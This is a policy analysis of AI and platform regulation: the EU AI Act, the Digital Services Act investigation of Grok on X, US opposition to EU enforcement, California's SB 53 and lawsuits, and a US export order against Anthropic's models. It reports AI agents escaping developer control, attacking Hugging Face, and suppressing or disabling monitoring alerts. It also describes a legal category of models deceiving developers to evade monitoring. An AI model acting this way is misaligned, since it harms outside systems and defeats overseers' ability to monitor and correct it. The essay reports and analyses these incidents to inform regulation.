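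The Commission official's interpretation gives a more sensible result for the victim, but Article 2 does not list harmful effects as a reason for the Act to apply to a company. The interpretation also fits poorly with duties meant to prevent harm, because the laboratory would learn only after the attack that it should have assessed the model under EU law before it. One argument in favour of the interpretation is that a developer cannot know in advance where an escaped agent will go, so a cautious developer might decide to meet the EU's standards from the start.

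The AI Office would have some leverage under any of the three interpretations. It could ask about the older model on sale in Paris, and it could examine the stronger model's history once the laboratory released that model there. The company in Lyon could also sue under ordinary law. In the United States, California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a legal nonprofit has brought a separate case under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's case completely without merit. Such lawsuits can compensate victims or punish a developer, but they do not give the AI Office access to a model before something goes wrong.

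### Keeping the strongest models inside

If the Act's duties begin only at release, the developer decides when they begin. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that never released its most capable model might never have to give the EU a risk assessment for it, even if the company ran thousands of copies on its own servers every day.

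Keeping a model internal protects the public from some dangers, such as misuse by criminals, who would have no access to it. It does little to prevent attacks like those in the summer's incidents, because OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face whether or not it was a customer. Internal models may also do the most consequential work, including helping to build their successors. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but signatories would have to evaluate their internal models for that ability only if the Act covers those models.

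One argument against regulating internal use is that the EU excluded research from the Act to avoid burdening it. A broad interpretation would also make European officials responsible for judging work done in California on models that no European can buy. The AI Office, which has a few dozen people to examine frontier models, would have many more models to supervise. These arguments support a limited rule, such as a duty to assess dangerous internal models and report escapes, more than they support having no rule. The EU could add such a duty to the Act. Apollo Research points out that California's law already explicitly mentions internal use.

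Clearer wording would not help regulators detect incidents. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened, and members of the AI Office's scientific panel have warned that many others may go unreported. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 cases of out-of-control AI in July, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The Commission was still relying on companies to disclose incidents in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been.

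## The Grok investigation and United States opposition to EU enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's questions. Elon Musk's social network, X, has instead gone to court over an earlier EU law, and the US government has asked to join the case on X's side.

That law, the Digital Services Act, sets rules for online platforms. The strictest apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Every year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. (The AI Act uses the same phrase for dangers from the most capable models.) The platforms must also assess a new feature before launching it if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission supervises these platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

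X has used Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, since 2024 to produce text and images for users and to add context to their posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. But because Grok was part of X, the Commission could already use the Digital Services Act to investigate whether X had dealt with the risks, though that act gave it no similar power over what xAI trained.

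### Millions of images

In late December 2025, xAI introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how X users found that it would undress people without their consent, and how the images flooded the platform. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors online platforms, estimated three million images of women and children, according to LexisNexis (2026).

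In September 2025 the Commission had already asked X about antisemitic posts by Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. On 8 January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, as GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported. The order preserved evidence but did not restrict what Grok could produce.

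The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including the spread of possible child sexual abuse material. It is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk report before introducing the features. At the same time, the Commission widened an older investigation to cover X's plan to let Grok help choose which posts people see.

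*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report discussed child sexual abuse material but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The duty to assess risks would have little effect if platforms could choose which features to leave out. The AI Act also relies on self-assessment, so it carries a similar risk.

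By 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening the investigation, the Commission had published no findings against X over Grok. Its order to keep documents was due to expire that month unless the Commission extended it. National regulators in the EU could not pursue the same suspected breaches under the Digital Services Act, because they lose that power when the Commission opens a case, according to the Commission's announcement as reproduced by IT-Online.

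### What X changed, and where

X first limited the image tool to paying users, according to a report reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (2026). By 15 January it had announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that the measures applied to all users, including subscribers. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise to stop Grok from undressing people where this is illegal. X's announcement limited the editing of photographs worldwide and the generation of new images in some regions.

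The changes came roughly three weeks after the feature appeared and before the Commission opened its investigation, so the formal case did not cause them, although the prospect of one may have helped. X was facing pressure from several governments at once, so the changes are hard to attribute to any one of them.

The restrictions also had gaps. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, and that guides to bypassing the limits were circulating publicly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

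A regional restriction protects victims poorly. If someone in a country without such a law generates a sexual image of a woman in Paris, X can hide the image from users in France, but people elsewhere can still see it. Regulators do not necessarily ask platforms to do more. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, states that the UK's Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

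American law gives companies another reason to limit changes to the region that requires them. In August 2025, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored them to satisfy foreign governments. A company that applied an EU rule to everyone could therefore face questions in the United States. This matters less for a ban on sexual images of children, which are also illegal in the United States, than for rules on speech that American law protects.

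### Faster regulators elsewhere

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, less than three weeks after the feature appeared. Both restored access within a month, after X promised safeguards. Blocking a service is much faster than proving a company broke the law, but it also cuts off lawful users and gives the company less chance to defend itself.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to reply and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission did. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it.

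Ofcom has been slower to reach a decision. In October, its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) confirmed that the case was still open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and related duties so it could make progress. It had also found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, which X fixed immediately when Ofcom raised it. This is clear evidence that a regulator changed the service, though Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the Grok reports that led to the investigation.

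British law also left a gap in Ofcom's powers over xAI. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that the company was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). Ofcom could examine Grok on X but said it could not investigate images that people created with the separate Grok service. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation.

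French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a letter two days later demanding that it stop. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about the safety of its AI products. The federal government has supported X in Europe, but that has not protected Musk's companies from lawsuits by American states.

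### Two years to a fine

The Commission's first case against X shows how long the Grok investigation could take. The Commission opened that case on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's paid blue tick misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its public database of advertisements was inadequate and that X blocked researchers from public data.

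X still had to fix the problems. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising database and researchers' access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission clarified several points in response and gave X six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan. That deadline is more than three years after the case opened, and an audit will follow it.

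Other cases have been slow too. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any decision.

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 | Time to that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertisements and data | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, under appeal | Almost two years to the fine |
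| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings | More than two and a half years |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | Under investigation | More than ten months |

The Commission can close a case without a fine if the company makes commitments. It closed an investigation into TikTok this way on the day it fined X, as Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) reports.

Delays like these would be a serious problem in AI regulation. Grok had only just launched when the Commission opened its first case against X, and xAI had released Grok 4 by the time the Commission fined X. A regulator that takes two years to judge a frontier model may be judging one that few people still use. The decision could still influence how the company assesses its next model, but it would come too late to prevent harm from the one under review.

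### Whose turnover?

The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of turnover, so the maximum depends on which company's turnover the Commission counts. If it counts €2 billion, the maximum is €120 million, the amount X has to pay. If it counts a wider group with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, and X's fine is 0.6% of turnover.

The European Commission took about eight pages of its decision to identify the provider of X. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Commission based the fine on the turnover either of a single economic unit that Musk ultimately controls or of X Holdings Corp. X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The Justice Department objects that the Commission looked past the corporate structure to Musk personally and involved companies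 he owns that are unrelated to X.

The court's answer could also affect AI developers. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, also measured worldwide, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, is a much larger business than xAI. A ruling under the Digital Services Act would not settle how to calculate a fine under the AI Act, but lawyers on either side could cite it.

The €120 million EU fine may be a small part of what X's conduct costs its owner. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. That is nearly four times the fine, which was for different conduct.

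### The American response

The US government objected to EU digital rules long before the Grok images appeared. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance criticised the Digital Services Act and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their control over American technology companies. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the US government considers responsible for censoring Americans. In August, President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies.

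The pressure increased after the fine on X, which Rubio called an attack on all American technology platforms. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued to treat American ones unfairly. It named several possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A European AI company could therefore face fees or restrictions because the EU had enforced its rules against an American platform.

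On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of digital policy when the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. They included Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its estimate of the Grok images a month later. Ahmed, who lives in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would defend its right to make its own rules.

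In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X and Musk in the General Court. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that this was the department's second intervention in three months for a company owned by Musk. The first was in an American lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The application may therefore reflect support for Musk as well as opposition to EU law.

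### Censorship, discrimination and jurisdiction

The charge of censorship fits these two cases poorly. The Commission fined X over misleading verification ticks, an advertising database and access to data, and did not order it to remove anyone's opinions. The Grok investigation is about sexual images of people who had not consented, some of them children. The objection is stronger against the Act's requirement that platforms deal with risks such as disinformation. Much disinformation is legal, and a company that fears a fine of 6% of turnover may remove more of it than the law requires.

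Most of the largest platforms are American, which the US government can cite as evidence of discrimination. But the Act's threshold is the number of users, and the Commission also enforces the Act against TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company. In July 2026 it sent TikTok preliminary findings that children's accounts did not meet safety standards, according to EUbusiness' *EU charges TikTok with breaching online safety rules for children* (2026). In November it told the company to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A neutral threshold can still place most of the burden on American companies, since Europe has few platforms of that size. This justifies examining the threshold closely but does not prove that the EU set it to harm Americans.

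The Justice Department makes a partly stronger argument about jurisdiction, that the Commission tried to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That describes X poorly, since X serves millions of Europeans through a company established in Ireland. The argument is more serious as an objection to counting the turnover of Musk's unrelated businesses.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens. He said the Commission enforced those laws objectively and had plenty of evidence to defend the fine in court. He also said he did not expect the case to affect tariff talks with the United States.

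### Did the pressure work?

The best evidence that American pressure affected EU decisions concerns their timing. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had stalled its first case against X while it tried to finish trade talks with the United States. In September, Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up a competition fine against Google because of concerns about American tariffs on European cars. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but each described a direct link between trade and a particular decision.

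United States opposition did not stop EU enforcement altogether. Despite the delays, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion within days of the Reuters report and fined X that December. It then opened the Grok investigation about a month after the visa bans.

It is harder to tell whether pressure made the penalties smaller. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the fine on X could exceed $1 billion, but the final fine was far lower. The Commission may have feared retaliation. However, the fine covered only part of the original case, because the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content. The Commission also says it based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

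Other decisions merely happened at a convenient time for the United States. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 despite the board's objections, but there is no public evidence that American pressure was the reason. The EU also relaxed parts of the AI Act that month, citing unfinished technical standards.

The slow pace of the Grok investigation is also only weak evidence of pressure. The Commission took about seven months to reach preliminary findings in its first case against X, but more than two and a half years in its case against Meta over scam advertisements. Ofcom, which does not answer to the EU, had not reached a provisional finding on X by October either.

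## California's law on frontier AI

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their competitors are based, has had a law written for these companies in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, but it requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

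### Whom the law covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

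The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hack that could do $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would not meet the definition, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

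### What a large developer must do

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The company must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". California's law therefore directly addresses internal use, which the EU's AI Act may or may not cover.

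The company chooses the framework's content, however. For example, the law requires it to describe its approach to using outside assessors but sets no minimum number of outside assessments. The company can also change the framework whenever it likes. It has 30 days to publish any material change, with a justification, so the change can take effect before the public hears of it.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The hypothetical San Francisco laboratory, which used its stronger model in-house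 for three months, might have sent the state one summary by the time it was ready to sell the model. It would not have needed the state's permission to use or release the model.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

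- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can give the state a warning before anyone has come to harm.

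The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

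Outside evaluators are not on the list of people an employee may tell, so this part of SB 53 would not protect conversations with METR like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak. It could protect a report of the same concern to the Attorney General.

### A million dollars per violation

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but the section does not mention them, so they do not face this penalty.

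The $1 million cap is small for a company of this size. A developer that only just qualifies, with revenue of $500 million, takes in that much in about seventeen and a half hours. The San Francisco laboratory, with revenue of $2 billion, takes it in in less than four and a half hours, and could face a fine of $60 million under the EU AI Act. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, or $1 million in less than half an hour.

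The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but the statute does not explain how to count them. If the laboratory used a model for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework required, a judge could impose at most $1 million by treating this as one violation, or up to $60 million by counting each day. A company might also lose customers and investors if a court ruled that it had misled the public about safety. That would probably worry a large developer more than a single penalty.

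### Models below the threshold

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were below this threshold. *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that many used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations (backslashN, 2026). The post adds that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The statute also counts that later training, so the figures and the legal threshold measure roughly the same thing.

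Anthropic did not say which models were above the threshold of 10^26 operations. One participant in the discussion thought the statement was consistent with the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having exceeded it. That is a guess, but which models exceed the threshold matters legally. Training a single model above it makes a company a frontier developer, which then has some duties that apply to the company as a whole and others that apply only to its models above the threshold.

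| Duty | Does it cover a frontier developer's models below the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and review it every year (large developers) | The company must have one, but it need only apply to models above the threshold |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
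| Make no false statement about catastrophic risk | No, because the act defines that risk by reference to models above the threshold |
| Make no false statement about following the framework (large developers) | Yes, if the statement concerns the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, because this part of the act refers to all foundation models |

SB 53 could therefore protect an employee who warns the Attorney General about a dangerous model, even if the law did not require the company to assess that model. But a company that has never trained a model above the threshold is not a frontier developer, so its staff do not have these protections, however capable its models or large its revenue.

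The threshold counts all the computation used to train a model, including later updates, so companies cannot avoid it by training in stages. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold of 10^26. A later update that takes another 2 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, making the updated model a frontier model. But if the developer trains a new model from scratch with more efficient methods, it may produce a better model that stays below the threshold.

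The legislature expected the definition to become outdated, so it required California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because the leading companies no longer publish many of the details outsiders need to estimate it.

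Testing what finished models can do would measure the danger more directly. Kaplan's figures show that measuring only the first stage of training would not be enough. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after that stage by a standard measure, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic suggests combining capability tests of finished models with measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Under a law based on such tests, however, a company would not know that the law applied until it had trained the model.

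Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 would be simpler. It would bring in more companies, but the heaviest duties would still apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass as an amendment, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model itself.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

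About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards for such a model, to guard against risks such as it deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

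OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

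The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that, based on the documents, the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

A company does not break the statute's ban on false statements if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not would not be a complete defence, though it might reduce the penalty. The Attorney General would also have to show that the model was above the compute threshold.

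The Midas Project cannot itself take the case to court under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court is known to have decided whose interpretation is right. Even so, under SB 53 a judge could now reject OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework, whereas before 2026 the company could have settled any doubt by announcing what it meant.

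In a similar dispute today, OpenAI could argue that only its newer Frontier Governance Framework is binding. The Attorney General could reply that the Preparedness Framework also counts, because the statute defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

### California sues OpenAI

California's first big safety case against a frontier developer relies mainly on laws much older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

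The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" can include a breach of another statute, the state could still use SB 53 to support its case. The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 penalises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public by claiming that it tested models under strict control. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers the whole community, as a factory leaking poison might.

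SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. The act does not require a company to keep its agents inside a test environment unless the company's own framework does. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that it did $1 billion of damage, so it may not have been a critical safety incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That comes closer to a critical safety incident, but the state would still have to show that the agents did this by deception and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

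The case also shows how much a company can keep from the public without necessarily breaking SB 53. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If none of the others met the law's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI did not have to report them to the Office of Emergency Services. Even if it had reported them, the public would not have seen the reports. The first annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised, is due from January 2027.

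Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, but the number of violations in this case could be much larger. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would bring one defendant's penalty to $1 million.

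The court order is more important than the money because it could limit what OpenAI does before it releases a model. Under the older laws, a judge could impose conditions on OpenAI's testing. SB 53 lets the state collect a penalty after a breach but has no provision for a judge to supervise how a company tests its models. The state may not get such an order, because it has to prove its allegations and nuisance law gives a judge little guidance on how secure a test environment for AI agents should be.

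OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The complaint about being singled out has some force, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins too. A company that reports problems openly may give prosecutors more evidence than one that doesn't.

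The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Bonta had served a subpoena on the company on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the state is right, it is having trouble getting basic facts from a company based in San Francisco, even though, unlike foreign governments, it has the power to compel answers.

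### Washington and the other states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous.

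An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration needs Congress to pass a law or a court to strike the state's law down. The administration mainly argues that a company should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that one state should not in effect write policy for the whole country. A single national standard would be simpler, and SB 53 partly allows for one, since California can accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on reporting incidents. But Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. If state rules were overridden without being replaced, developers would go back to making voluntary promises.

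California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Penalties under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law was due to take effect in January 2027. The state laws overlap enough that a developer can probably meet most of their requirements with one framework, which weakens the complaint that state legislation would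 leave developers with fifty sets of rules.

### Who writes the rules

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, describes SB 53 as setting a low floor, under which a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it and changes it as needed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. The law may even reward vague promises, because a company that promises "appropriate" measures is much harder to catch in a violation than one that commits to ten precise safeguards.

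In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 does not make such a change unlawful, but if the policy Anthropic rewrote counted as its framework under the act, the company would have had to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the day it made the change.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave society unprotected against serious risks. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety measures, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims. The law also gives the public a safeguard that voluntary frameworks lacked, because a company that secretly breaks a published promise now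 risks a lawsuit.

That defence works only if the state can find the broken promise. The act gives California no right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The Attorney General can issue a subpoena, but the state's complaint against OpenAI suggests that a company may hand over very little in response. The act's critics are therefore right that it places few limits on what a developer trains or releases. It does more to limit what a developer can say about its own conduct without legal risk, and a company can reduce that risk by promising less.

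Two days after suing OpenAI, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). State standards would remove the advantage of writing a vague framework, because a company could no longer choose the test it had to pass.

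## The United States order that took Anthropic's models offline

California's frontier AI law gives the state no power to stop a release, but the federal government stopped one in June 2026. An order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, three days after launching them. The department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, rather than a law about AI.

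### A voluntary framework with a disclaimer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an executive order in response and invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it in late May. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

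The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to give it to other trusted partners. They could also work with the government to choose those partners.

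The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority to require a licence, but the order does not rule out licensing under other laws, because another clause preserves the powers those laws give to government departments. A company could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights against the government.

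### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

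The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

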